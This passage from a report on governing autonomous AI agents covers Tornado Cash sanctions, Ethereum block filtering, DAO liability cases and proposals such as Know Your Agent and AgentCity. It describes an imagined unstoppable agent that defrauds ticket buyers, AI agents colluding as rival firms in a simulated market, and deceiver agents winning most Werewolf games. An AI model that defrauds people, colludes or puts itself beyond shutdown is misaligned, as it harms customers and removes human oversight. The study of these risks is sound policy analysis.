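still in the pools in June 2025. This is hard to square with a loss of two-thirds that never reversed. Some of the money may belong to people who lost their secret number or were afraid to withdraw. Even so, someone using the 1 ETH pool could hide among as many as 2,944 deposits. Tornado Cash had lost most of its traffic but was still usable.

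Several things drove people away from Tornado Cash without changing its contracts. The main websites for using it went offline, and some exchanges blocked money that had passed through it. Wallets, the programs people use to manage cryptocurrency, disabled access or displayed warnings. Some companies that pass users' requests to the blockchain refused to forward requests to use Tornado Cash, and well-known developers distanced themselves from the project. Use fell about as steeply on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon as on Ethereum, even though those two networks have weaker ties to the United States. Cristodaro and colleagues think this was partly because the same wallets serve all three.

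A privacy pool is also unusually sensitive to this kind of pressure, because each person who leaves makes it less private for everyone else. The study doesn't cover copies of Tornado Cash or other services, and some users may have moved to those. The sanctions didn't keep out the criminals who had prompted them. In March 2024 the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic reported that Lazarus was using Tornado Cash again.

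### The court ruling and the prosecutions

A month after the sanctions began, six Ethereum users sued the Treasury. A federal court in Texas ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The judges held that a contract nobody can alter isn't property, because nobody owns it, controls it or can keep others from using it. They left it to Congress to update the law. The ruling did not protect contracts that somebody can still change. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list four months after the ruling.

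Prosecutors pursued the people who wrote the code. A Dutch court convicted the Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024. It sentenced him to 64 months in prison for facilitating $1.2 billion of laundering between July 2019 and August 2022, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction*. The Treasury's figure for much the same period was $7 billion. Pertsev appealed, and a Dutch court let him leave prison during the appeal, according to Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal*. DL News' *Jailed dev Alexey Pertsev gets a boost from ‘relevant’ Tornado Cash ruling* reported that his lawyer considered the American ruling relevant to the appeal, though it doesn't bind Dutch judges.

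In the United States, prosecutors charged Tornado Cash developers Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023. Semenov was still at large when Storm stood trial in New York two years later. Storm's lawyers argued that making a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses isn't a crime in itself, and that the developers had tried to block some users. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that after nearly a week of deliberation, the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on the other two charges, which concerned money laundering and sanctions. Prosecutors could seek a retrial on those two.

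The appeals court's ruling therefore gave the contracts much more protection than it gave their developers. Jailing the developers couldn't stop the contracts from running, but it may discourage other programmers from writing similar ones.

### Filtering Ethereum's blocks

A Tornado Cash transaction takes effect only when a validator adds a block that contains it. Most validators don't put their blocks together themselves, because the order of transactions can be worth a lot of money. If a coin is cheaper on one exchange than on another, for example, whoever trades first pockets the difference. Specialist companies called builders look for such opportunities. Since September 2022, most blocks have reached Ethereum in four steps:

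1. Users send their transactions to a public queue, or privately to a builder.
2. Builders arrange the transactions into blocks and offer to pay the validator whose turn it is.
3. Relays, services that stand between builders and validators, collect the blocks and pass on the best offer without showing the block's contents.
4. The validator signs an offer, usually the highest, and the relay releases the full block.

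Hiding a block's contents from validators stops them from stealing builders' trading ideas. Ethereum's designers also hoped it would prevent censorship, since nobody could easily pressure validators into rejecting transactions they couldn't see. But it let relays filter blocks before validators received them.

*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues, 2023) found 11 relays, four of which had promised to comply with US sanctions. The largest of the four, Flashbots, delivered more than half of all Ethereum blocks between November 2022 and January 2023. Flashbots couldn't add a block by itself, freeze anyone's money or make other relays filter transactions. But any validator that took blocks only from Flashbots also accepted its filter, whether or not the validator cared about the sanctions.

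On the first day, about 20% of Ethereum's blocks came through relays. Compliant relays delivered more than 80% of those, or about 16% of all blocks. By early November, relays delivered more than 85% of all blocks, and filtering had spread with them. Haig's *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets* reported in October that most blocks appeared to leave out sanctioned transactions. Blockworks, citing the tracking site MEV Watch, reported that the share peaked at 79%.

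Validators then began moving to relays that didn't filter. By the end of March 2023, compliant relays delivered just over 45% of relay blocks, and The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* later reported a further fall.

Sanctioned transactions still got through because some validators always accepted them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *SoK* that between September and November 2022 the median wait was 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions, 68% longer than the 8.87 seconds for others. Waits were probably longer when filtering peaked. If 79% of blocks had left out a transaction and the rest had accepted it, the average wait would have been about 57 seconds. Someone who leaves money in a privacy pool for days would hardly notice. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026), a proposal for strengthening Ethereum against filtering, accordingly defines censorship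 as a delay, measured by the number of consecutive blocks that leave out a transaction they could have included.

The filters also missed some sanctioned transactions. Heimbach and colleagues found that every compliant relay had delivered blocks containing them, including 1,451 blocks from Flashbots. That was only 0.21% of Flashbots' blocks, compared with 5.4% at bloXroute's largest relay, which didn't filter. Many of the misses came after the Treasury added addresses to its list. Flashbots took two days to apply an update in November 2022, and three months after a February 2023 update it still had not applied it.

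Haig quotes Martin Köppelmann, co-founder of the blockchain company Gnosis, who warned in October 2022 that the filtering majority could create a fully censored chain if it stopped voting for unfiltered blocks. The majority never stopped voting for those blocks.

Builders can also leave out transactions before a relay sees the block, and figures on relays don't include this filtering. Brownworth and colleagues found that some large builders began doing this after the Texas court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. According to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), the two largest validators together added about 40% of Ethereum's blocks and got nearly all of their blocks with such transactions from one company, Titan Builder. If Titan had started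 leaving these transactions out, they might have waited much longer to be added.

Because blocks containing these transactions paid 15% to 23% less than others, Liberty Street Economics suggests that these validators accepted them on principle. But a validator can choose only among the offers available when its turn comes, so these validators may not have given up any money. Some may have taken the highest offer without thinking about Tornado Cash. Whatever their motives, the network's openness depended on a few companies' choices. *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* (Boss and Bodó, 2025) found that builders, relays and validators behaved very differently from one another, although Ethereum's designers had intended the system to be credibly neutral.

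### When Ethereum reversed a theft

Nobody can alter Tornado Cash's pools unless Ethereum itself changes. Ethereum's community did change the network in 2016, to undo a theft. The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, had raised about $150 million in ETH, Ethereum's currency. Its contract sent each payment before updating the recipient's balance. On 17 June an attacker used a program that repeatedly requested another payment before the balance was updated, and took about 3.6 million ETH, then worth roughly $50 million.

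The fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate a response. The developers first proposed that miners, who still added the blocks in 2016, should refuse any transaction that moved the stolen money. Researchers then found that this plan would let anyone clog the network without paying fees. They could send transactions that required a lot of computation and tried to move the stolen money only at the end. Miners would do all the computation, then reject the transaction and collect no fee.

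The developers instead released a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the fund's money, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. In an online poll weighted by holdings, about 87% of votes favoured this, but the voters held only around one coin in twenty. Most miners and users adopted the new version on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. A minority who thought nobody should rewrite a contract's results continued the old record as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

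The reversal was possible because the stolen money hadn't moved, many influential people had invested in the fund, and Ethereum was only a year old. Persuading people to delete Tornado Cash would be far harder, since many Ethereum users defend it and deleting it would set a precedent for every other contract. Some harms can't be reversed this way, because returning the payment for stolen hospital records would leave the buyer with the records.

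### What may be different for agents

The code survived in all these cases, but people kept using it only where they could still get what they needed from others. Napster's users needed the company's index. Tornado Cash's users needed wallets, websites and enough other users to hide their transactions among, and they lost much of all three. Bitcoin's miners needed cheap electricity and a country that would let them use it, and they found both abroad. A few famous cases can't establish a general rule, particularly because people rarely study networks that failed without attracting attention.

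Agents depend on others more than a smart contract does. Tornado Cash's contracts cost their developers nothing to keep available and would still work after a year without users, but an agent needs a running computer and a capable model the whole time it operates. If cloud companies and model providers refused to serve a network's agents, as wallet providers and websites refused to serve Tornado Cash, the network might shrink even faster than Tornado Cash did. But moving an agent can be much easier than moving a Bitcoin mine, because the miners had to ship tonnes of equipment, while the owner of an agent with an open-weight model can copy its files to a machine in another country within hours.

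Deterrence may also work less well on AI agents. Many people avoided Tornado Cash because they feared prosecution or a bad reputation, or because it had become a nuisance to use. An agent can't be imprisoned, it can keep retrying failed transactions, and if it can write code, it may not need a website to use a smart contract. But its principal can still be deterred, and most principals would probably tell their agents to avoid a sanctioned service. A model provider could also train its models to refuse such services, which might work more consistently than warning millions of people.

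The difference matters most when a few principals can't be deterred. Suppose 100 people use a network and the threat of punishment drives away 95 of them. If each person acts alone, use falls by 95%. But if each of the remaining five runs 20 agents, the network is as busy as before. Limiting how much computing power those five can use could still reduce this activity.

Pressure of this kind also affects careful users first. Agents that check sanctions lists would leave a service as soon as it was listed, while agents whose principals had removed the check would stay. The remaining activity could therefore be more harmful on average, even if there was much less of it.

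## Who answers for harm when no one runs the network

Suppose someone using a false name writes an agent that resells concert tickets. They give it $5,000 in cryptocurrency and an open-weight model, and launch it on a marketplace where volunteers rent out their computers. The agent keeps the only key to its money inside a sealed chip, so even its creator can't take the money back or shut the agent down. The agent also issues tokens, whose holders share the agent's profits and vote on which concerts it covers. The creator keeps 20% of the tokens and sells the rest.

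The agent sells real tickets for three months, then starts taking money for tickets it never buys. By the time word spreads, 500 people have paid $400 each, or $200,000 in all. The agent spends $2,000 of this on computers and network fees and pays the other $198,000 to its token holders. One buyer, a nurse, wants the $400 back.

### Whom the nurse could blame

The launcher gained $39,600. They may not have expected fraud, but they knew they were giving an agent money, a reason to make more and no off switch. They could have kept a key, or had a smart contract hold each payment until the buyer got into the concert. The launcher is the obvious person to sue, but the nurse knows only a false name for them.

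The company that trained the model earned nothing, because anyone can download the model for free, and it never knew the agent existed. It could have trained the model to refuse to commit fraud, though people who download a model can retrain it.

The computers' owners shared a little under $2,000. They couldn't see what they were hosting, and if one had unplugged a machine, the marketplace would have moved the agent to another.

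The developers of the payment protocol gained nothing from the sales. They knew that some criminals would use it, just as people who print banknotes know that some criminals will use them, but they could hardly have written a rule that blocked only payments for fake tickets.

The other token holders gained by far the most, $158,400. Some may have wondered why profits had jumped. They could vote on concerts but not on shutting down the agent, so a worried holder could do little except sell.

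Hu and Rong describe how those responsible for each system beneath an agent can fairly refer a complaint about harm to somebody else. Cable companies don't read the traffic they carry, validators don't check what a payment is for, and the maker of a sealed chip can't open it remotely. The agent itself is software, which no court can fine or imprison. Hu and Rong compare this to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to an outcome but none of them did enough to deserve the blame. The result is an accountability gap, in which harm occurs but no party both controlled the agent and can be held responsible. The gap tends to widen as an agent's infrastructural hardness increases, because each protection against interference removes someone who could have stepped in.

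Someone who launches an agent they can't control has chosen to give up control, and a court could treat that choice as the wrongful act. Similarly, someone who lets a lorry roll down a hill without a driver can't excuse themselves by saying they couldn't steer it. Hu and Rong therefore go too far when they conclude that traditional accountability mechanisms are "categorically inapplicable" to such agents. They come close to recognising the launcher's responsibility when they mention "moral entanglement", the idea that people can be responsible for an agent's later actions without controlling it from day to day.

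Much of the gap is practical, then, because the nurse can't find the launcher. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, similarly finds that existing regulation can make a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but that the case of anonymous developers on decentralised systems remains unresolved. Even finding the launcher might not be enough, because the agent could keep selling fake tickets while its creator was in prison, and nobody could reverse the payments.

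*AI Identity* (2026), a review of the technology and standards for identifying agents, found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. Even without a special framework, judges can sometimes apply old rules on fraud, negligence and partnership to new kinds of business. American judges have already done this with organisations whose defenders called them mere software.

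### The DAO cases

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its money and many of its rules in smart contracts, and people who hold its tokens vote on decisions. The investment fund whose losses Ethereum's community reversed in 2016 was an early example. Many DAOs never register as a company, so it is unclear whether their members are personally liable for what the organisation does.

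In August 2021, the founders of bZx, a platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money, transferred control from their company to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later named Ooki. In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, sued the DAO for operating an illegal trading platform. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* explains that the regulator delivered the court papers through a chat box and an online forum. Nobody came to defend the DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who thought that anyone who appeared in court would have shown that they were a member and might have become personally liable.

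The regulator won by default in June 2023. The CFTC (2023) announced that the judge had held the DAO to be a "person" under commodities law, fined it $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading. The judge also ordered web hosts and domain name companies to take down its website. The judgment was against the DAO, not individual members. In a separate administrative order, the regulator had found the founders liable for the DAO's debts, partly because they were members. Because nobody argued the other side in court, the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

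Nineteen bZx customers, who had lost about $1.7 million between them, brought their own case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. In November 2021 a hacker had tricked a bZx developer into exposing private keys and drained about $55 million. According to the customers, one of those keys was the only way to change the protocol or move its money, so a supposedly decentralised organisation had depended on one person's caution.

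In March 2023 the judge let most of their case proceed, as Midpage's *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) summarises. He found it plausible that the token holders had formed a general partnership, a business whose partners are personally liable for its debts. The claims continued against one founder and two investment firms. He dismissed the claims against two companies because the customers hadn't adequately alleged that those companies were partners, and against the other founder because they hadn't shown that a Californian court had power over him. Frankel (2023), in a Reuters *Column*, observed that under this reasoning anyone eligible to vote in the DAO in 2021 could be liable. The defendants pointed out that any customers who held tokens might therefore be liable for their own losses, but the judge saw no clear conflict at that stage.

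*Samuels v. Lido DAO* concerned Lido, a service that pools deposits to earn the rewards Ethereum pays validators. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. Dolphin, a company that disclaimed any connection with Lido, argued that Lido was just software and that nobody could sue it. Judge Chhabria (2024) replied that Lido's alleged actions were those of "an entity run by people". According to the complaint, Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and employed more than 70 people. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they don't intend to.

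Samuels argued that the partners were those who could take a meaningful part in running Lido. Chhabria kept three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, in the case because Samuels alleged that they had helped govern Lido or announced plans to. He dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens. He left open whether the evidence would show that the partners were only the founders or everyone who held a token.

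Neither ruling found anyone liable, because at this stage judges assume that the plaintiff's claims are true and decide only whether the case can continue. Donoho (2025) reports in *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* that a later ruling in the Lido case, in September 2025, concerned only whether the dispute belonged in private arbitration. The court found that the defence had lost any right to arbitrate by litigating for months first. The Ninth Circuit (2025) reached the same conclusion about Andreessen Horowitz's management company in a similar case that October.

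Another appeals court gave more protection to people who write code. According to Donoho, the Second Circuit held in *Risley v. Universal Navigation* in February 2025 that someone who only writes a decentralised exchange's smart contracts was not plausibly a seller of the tokens traded there. The ruling is about securities law, but it fits the idea that writing a protocol is different from running a business on it.

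A lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm warned that under the partnership theory even posting in a forum could create liability, according to The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*. A lawyer quoted by DL News answered that the order only lets the case proceed and sets no precedent. The law professor Eric Goldman raises a more lasting objection in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*. If every token carries a vote, it is hard to say which holders are partners, and someone who buys tokens later could take on unlimited liability for old debts. He notes that the founders could have avoided this by forming a corporation or another entity that protects investors.

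Partnership law could help the nurse a great deal, because a court can order any one partner to pay the whole debt and leave that partner to collect the others' shares of it. The nurse would need to find only one wealthy partner. But someone who held 0.1% of the tokens and received $198 could owe $200,000. Samuels's test would spare small holders who never took part in running the business, which seems much fairer, but it would also give designers a reason to issue tokens without votes. If nobody voted, the nurse would have trouble showing that anyone carried on the business together, and the agent would have even less human oversight.

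### Know Your Agent

Banks must check who their customers are under rules called Know Your Customer. Know Your Agent would apply the same idea to software. Chaffer lists four minimum requirements, which would work like this for the ticket seller:

1. **A verifiable identity.** The agent uses a cryptographic key to prove that it is the agent it claims to be, not an impostor.
2. **A link to a principal.** A credential shows that an identified person or organisation authorised the agent.
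3. **Stated limits of authority.** The credential might let the agent sell tickets and hold up to $4,000 of buyers' money until the principal revokes the permission.
4. **A record of conduct.** Investigators can check afterwards whether the agent stayed within those limits.

The nurse's wallet could request all this before paying. An agent would fail the requirement for a link to a principal if its launcher had never given anyone a real name.

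Sealed chips could even help with these checks because, as Hu and Rong explain, they can produce a cryptographic proof that the code running inside matches an expected version. A buyer could then confirm that the seller is running its registered program without anyone looking inside. But the proof wouldn't show how the AI model in that program will act later.

Nobody could make every agent on a permissionless network meet the four requirements. Shops, exchanges and wallet companies would have to enforce them by refusing agents that didn't meet them. Those agents could still trade with one another and with careless buyers, and could still get a number from ERC-8004's identity registry, which doesn't require anyone to disclose who is behind an agent. Most people will never inspect a credential, so the nurse would be safe only if a wallet checked it automatically. *AI Identity* also found that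 no technical standard yet covers the full life of a delegation.

### Registration as the price of legal standing

Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that birth registration and official identity systems give people access to courts and other legal protections, and that nothing similar exists for agents. They would require agents to register to gain legal standing. A principal might register an agent with a public body and accept responsibility for it, and courts would then enforce the agent's contracts. Courts would not help an unregistered agent collect from a customer who refused to pay.

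Courts could enforce this rule by declining to act, without finding or stopping anyone. An agent that leases a warehouse or sells on credit would have a strong reason to register. The ticket agent would have almost no reason to, because it takes payment in advance and delivers nothing, so it never needs to sue anyone. A state could also punish people who launch unregistered agents, but it would first have to find them.

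Hadfield and Koh mention that the law could also make agents legal persons, able to sue and be sued in their own names as corporations can. The nurse could then sue the ticket agent directly, but the agent has already paid out its money. Company law often lets creditors recover payouts that left a company unable to pay its debts, and agents would need a similar rule.

Someone would also have to work out which agent to sue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) warns that agents will split and multiply in huge numbers, and that liability won't work if no one can identify which AI caused an accident. It proposes "A-corps", corporations through which agents would have legal rights and duties and be connected to humans. If 50 copies of the ticket agent shared an A-corp's account, the nurse could claim against that account without proving which copy took the $400. The copies would also have a reason to keep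 out any that might lose their money, so the state wouldn't have to judge which copies shared the same goals. This depends on agents responding to financial losses, and an agent that a hacker has taken over might not.

### Deposits and insurance

A deposit would make some money available even if the launcher had disappeared. Suppose a dishonest seller expects to steal G before anyone proves the fraud, and to lose a deposit of D with probability p. The fraud still pays if

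G > pD.

If the seller can take $200,000 and has a 50% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $400,000 to deter the fraud. Few honest ticket sellers could afford that.

A better rule would limit the buyers' money an agent can hold to the size of its deposit. An agent with a $4,000 deposit could have only ten unfilled orders of $400 at a time. If it vanished, all ten buyers could be refunded from the deposit. A small developer could start with one order and expand gradually. A smart contract could enforce the limit on payments that pass through it, but someone would have to judge whether each ticket was genuine. An agent without a deposit could ask buyers to pay it directly, and only their wallets or the marketplace where it advertises could block or discourage those payments.

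Insurance ties up much less money than a deposit. If one agent in 1,000 causes $20,000 of losses in a year, the average loss is $20 per agent. An insurer might charge $30 per agent, whereas a deposit large enough to cover the loss would lock up $20,000. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect agents and charge careless principals more. Ordinary policies usually exclude fraud by the customer, so a law would have to require insurers to pay victims in those cases.

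Many countries make drivers buy insurance, and police can stop a car that has none. Nobody patrols a permissionless network, so exchanges and shops would have to ask agents for proof of cover, and uninsured agents would keep trading elsewhere. Some countries also charge insured drivers a little extra to compensate the victims of uninsured ones. A similar fund could repay the nurse without finding the person responsible, though honest principals would pay for other people's frauds. The fund would also need to guard against swindlers who staged losses with their own agents to claim compensation.

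### Privacy, small developers and new gatekeepers

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that would record, in a form software can check, that an identified legal person stands behind an agent. The registrar would hold the person's name, and the other party to a deal would learn it only if the agent presented it. If every agent carried its principal's name instead, shops could learn who was reading about an illness or looking for a divorce lawyer. If the ticket agent had been in the registry, the nurse could ask a court to order the registrar to reveal who launched it.

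The registrar's list would still attract hackers, and a government might demand the names behind agents that criticize it. Two registrars could each hold half of an encrypted record, so neither could read it alone. Agents could also show each shop a different number, which would stop shops from combining their records. These measures would make secret surveillance harder, but a government that could compel both registrars could still get the names.

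Registration fees and paperwork would burden small developers most. Lawmakers could exempt agents below some limit, but a swindler could then run 1,000 agents, each just under it. The limit would have to apply to each principal's agents combined, so even exempt developers would need to prove who they were.

A registrar that keeps every name secret can still turn people away or cancel their agents' registration. Chaffer warns that if agents depend on centralised registries, a handful of institutions will become gatekeepers. If several registrars competed, someone turned away by one could try another, but swindlers would look for the one with the weakest checks. A law could make registrars compensate victims whenever they couldn't produce a real person behind an agent. Registrars would then check much more carefully, but they might also reject honest applicants whose documents were hard to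 verify, such as refugees.

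## Ways to divide authority among protocols, companies and states

A registrar can reject an applicant, a shop can refuse a registered agent, and a state can order either of them to reverse its decision. Several proposals would settle in advance who has the final say on which decisions. Most exist only on paper, and the few relevant experiments have tested parts of them in simulated markets.

### Delegation and permission

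Chaffer would let users decide whether an agent acts on their behalf, and let sites decide whether it may act there. A shopper could authorize an agent to spend up to $120 on running shoes, and could later withdraw that authority. Amazon could refuse to let the agent buy the shoes on its site, but it couldn't rule that the agent didn't represent the shopper.

Shared protocols would carry Chaffer's Know Your Agent credentials, which record the authority delegated to an agent. Every shop could then read the same credential instead of making agents register under its own scheme.

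This is close to where American law stood after Amazon v. Perplexity, when customers could use the tool and Amazon could still block it. The division describes that dispute well but doesn't resolve it. Chaffer warns of "agentic inequality", in which an agent with perfect credentials may be useless because the owners of data and services keep it out. Chaffer wants the people affected to help write rules that balance open access against platforms' security, but doesn't say who decides when a shopper disputes a shop's refusal to admit an agent.

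Komaitis and Chowdhury are more concerned with a split between two groups of experts. People in internet governance work on infrastructure, technical standards and digital rights, while people in AI governance work on how companies train models and whether the models are safe. Suppose the shoe buyer's agent hires a courier's agent, which hires a third agent to fill in a customs form. Even if all three models passed safety tests and A2A carried their messages perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether the buyer had agreed to give the third agent a home address.

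Komaitis and Chowdhury want the two groups to build an "authority layer" for the internet. It would connect the separate work on MCP, A2A and agent identity, so that every action traces back to a person or organisation that authorised it and can withdraw the permission. They don't say who should make which decisions. They think the technical standards are easier than deciding how to split responsibility along the chain, where powerful companies will take part in the negotiations. Like Chaffer, they present their proposal in an essay and report no test of it.

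### One organisation, a common agreement or neither

Who has authority may also depend on where an agent is working. A framework prepared for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), sorts agents' environments by the minimum governance that any two agents there are sure to share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, so it sets all the rules and can stop anything the agents do. An example is an insurer that uses its own agents to process claims.

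Under federated governance, several organisations use a shared system under a common agreement, and each controls its own agents. The agreement can define acceptable conduct, name arbitrators and set a period during which large deals can be cancelled. The system's software can enforce message formats and restrict agents to monitored channels. For example, couriers could share a marketplace where their agents bid for deliveries, and no courier could inspect or shut down another's agents.

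In open environments, agents deal with strangers, and no single agreement binds them all. Any enforcement comes from shared infrastructure, such as identity registries and reputation systems, which covers only agents whose owners choose to use it. A company can protect itself by giving its agent very few powers, or by letting it deal with others only through infrastructure the company trusts. The company should not rely on the agent's judgement of strangers. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceiver won 70% of games.

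Reid and colleagues find two large gaps in open environments. Let's Encrypt issues free certificates to websites, but no equivalent service issues widely trusted identities to agents. Nobody can halt a failure that spreads across platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for trying. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that agents with no shared protocol, norms or way to resolve disputes don't form a society. Agents that use A2A share a protocol, but it can't settle disputes such as whether a courier lost a pair of shoes.

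The framework helps a company understand where its control ends. It is an analysis with no experiment of its own, and it assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in every interaction. It therefore doesn't cover two individuals' agents trading a stolen list of hospital patients, the case that existing institutions find hardest to handle.

### Agent markets with a boundary

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on the boundary between agents' markets and the human economy. They define its "permeability" as how much events on one side can affect the other. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident, and they worry about something like the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. If agents traded in their own currency and people controlled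 its exchange for ordinary money, a crash among agents might do less damage to the human economy.

Their proposals spread decisions widely:

- The market's designers choose which agents may enter and how money crosses the boundary.
- AI overseers watch trades and enforce basic rules.
- Automated adjudicators can put a temporary hold on an account or a transaction.
- Human experts decide only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.
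- Regulators can punish offenders and revoke agents' credentials. A law might even ban dealings with unregistered agents.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user's agent the same starting budget to bid for shared resources such as computing power, so that rich users can't outbid everyone else. Equal budgets may not be enough. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third, which gave businesses that replied first a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Newer models may be less prone to this, but if they aren't, a market with equal rules would still favour whoever had the fastest machines.

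The boundary is also hard to maintain. No single company or government controls how permeable it is, and a fully sealed market would be useless for buying real shoes. A follow-up paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), proposes that agents get outside data only through vetted gateways and that people check agents' outputs before they affect the real world. If a reviewer earning $20 an hour spent ten seconds on each purchase, the check would cost less than six cents. A shop could afford that, but the reviewer couldn't learn much about the purchase in that time.

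*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends small trials of such markets, for example to run a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles, but does not report any.

### AgentCity

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, would let agents write some of the rules themselves. Agents legislate, software executes and humans adjudicate:

1. At least five agents sponsor a proposal for dividing up a piece of work.
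2. The agents debate it and rank the options. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% must take part.
3. Software checks the winning proposal against limits that humans have set, then turns it into a smart contract with a budget, a deadline and a quality standard.
4. Agents compete for the tasks, and software checks and records the results.
5. If something looks wrong, software freezes the task and a panel of at least five humans takes over.

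Humans write the constitution, the voting procedure and the formula for agents' reputations, and agents can't change them. Every agent has a human owner, who deposits money and can lose it if the agent misbehaves. A panel can freeze or unfreeze agents, penalise their owners and amend the constitution.

Because each agent has one vote, a principal with 10,000 agents has 10,000 votes. The deposits make votes expensive, but a rich principal can still buy them. Software would check for suspiciously similar rankings, though Ruan and Zhang admit that it might miss small groups, or groups that cooperate only on important votes. They also calculate that bribing enough of the panel would cost 67% to 80% of the value of the project at stake, and conclude that this would be irrational. But someone who could take the project's full value would still profit, unless the watchdog they also propose caught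 the bribe.

Nobody has shown that AgentCity works. When Ruan and Zhang published the design in April 2026, they had completed only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts. Their main experiments, planned as 40 simulated runs with 200 agents each, were still in progress, and they describe all their claims as hypotheses. In the main experiment, a program with fixed decision rules replaces the human panel, so even excellent results would be weak evidence of how real people would judge.

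*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a larger version of the design that runs on the NetX blockchain and uses its token. Ruan illustrates it with an imagined cross-border settlement, not a trial. Ruan and Zhang both work for the NetX Foundation, so they have an interest in the design's success.

### What enforced rules did in a simulated market

The closest thing to a test of these ideas is a simpler experiment. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents play rival firms that repeatedly chose how much of several products to make. Such firms can both profit by dividing the market, each leaving some products to the other, but customers then pay more.

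The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs with no rules against it. A written instruction not to collude did not reliably reduce it. Under the third condition, the rules and penalties were public, and software looked for signs of collusion and applied the penalties. Severe collusion occurred in 5.6% of those runs.

This is good evidence that agents under pressure to make money need more than a code of conduct. It is much weaker evidence about who should hold authority on an open network. The researchers wrote the rules, could see what every firm produced and ran a market that no firm could leave, which amounts to singular governance. Real agents might avoid the penalties by trading elsewhere.

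### Who could stop an agent

The arrangements give the power to stop an agent to very different people:

| Arrangement | Who can stop an agent | How fast | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation and permission | The principal, or each site for its own pages | At once, but one site at a time | No procedure beyond ordinary courts |
| Singular governance | The organisation that runs the system | At once | Anyone the organisation agrees to hear |
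| Federated governance | Each member for its own agents; the shared system for what passes between them | Automatic limits at once; disputes at human speed | Members, to the agreed arbitrators |
| Open environment | Each participant, for its own dealings | At once for those dealings; no halt for the whole network | No one has a body to appeal to |
| Agent market with a boundary | AI overseers and automated adjudicators, then human experts | Holds within moments; human review later | Humans review hard cases, but principals have no stated right to demand it |
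| AgentCity | Software, then the human panel | Freezes at once; the panel's speed is untested | The same panel can lift a freeze |

Komaitis and Chowdhury's chain of permission could be added to any of these ways to divide authority. It would help people find an agent's principal, but it wouldn't determine whether the agent should stop.

### Mass spam

An agent that sends 1,000 advertisements a second will send 10 million in under three hours, so only automatic measures can do much good. Checking the agent's delegated authority would not stop it, because its principal did order the messages. Under Chaffer's division, as in an open environment, each site has to detect and refuse the spam separately. A regulator might later trace and fine the principal, but people would already have received the messages.

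A federated system can do better by capping how many messages each member sends. A member who thinks the cap is unfair can appeal to the arbitrators. In a market like the one DeepMind proposes, an overseer could freeze the sender within seconds, but it might also freeze a charity sending flood warnings. The charity would need a human decision within minutes, which the proposal doesn't guarantee.

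AgentCity's agents could vote for a similar cap. Without one, AgentCity's software might not detect the spammer, because it checks for changes in an agent's behaviour, and this agent may have sent spam since its first day.

### A rival's shopping agent

Suppose Meta's Muse met every reasonable security requirement, but Amazon still wanted to exclude it because it competes with Amazon's own assistant. Under Chaffer's division, Amazon decides immediately and Meta has nobody to appeal to. The result on Amazon's site is the same under singular governance and in an open environment, though in an open environment Muse can try other shops.

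A federated agreement could require members to admit any agent that passes an independent test, and an arbitrator could hear Meta's complaint. But Amazon wouldn't have to join, and the largest retailers might write an agreement that suited them. The agent market has a similar weakness. *Virtual Agent Economies* gives a marketplace as its example of a body that issues credentials, so Amazon could exclude Muse by refusing it a credential.

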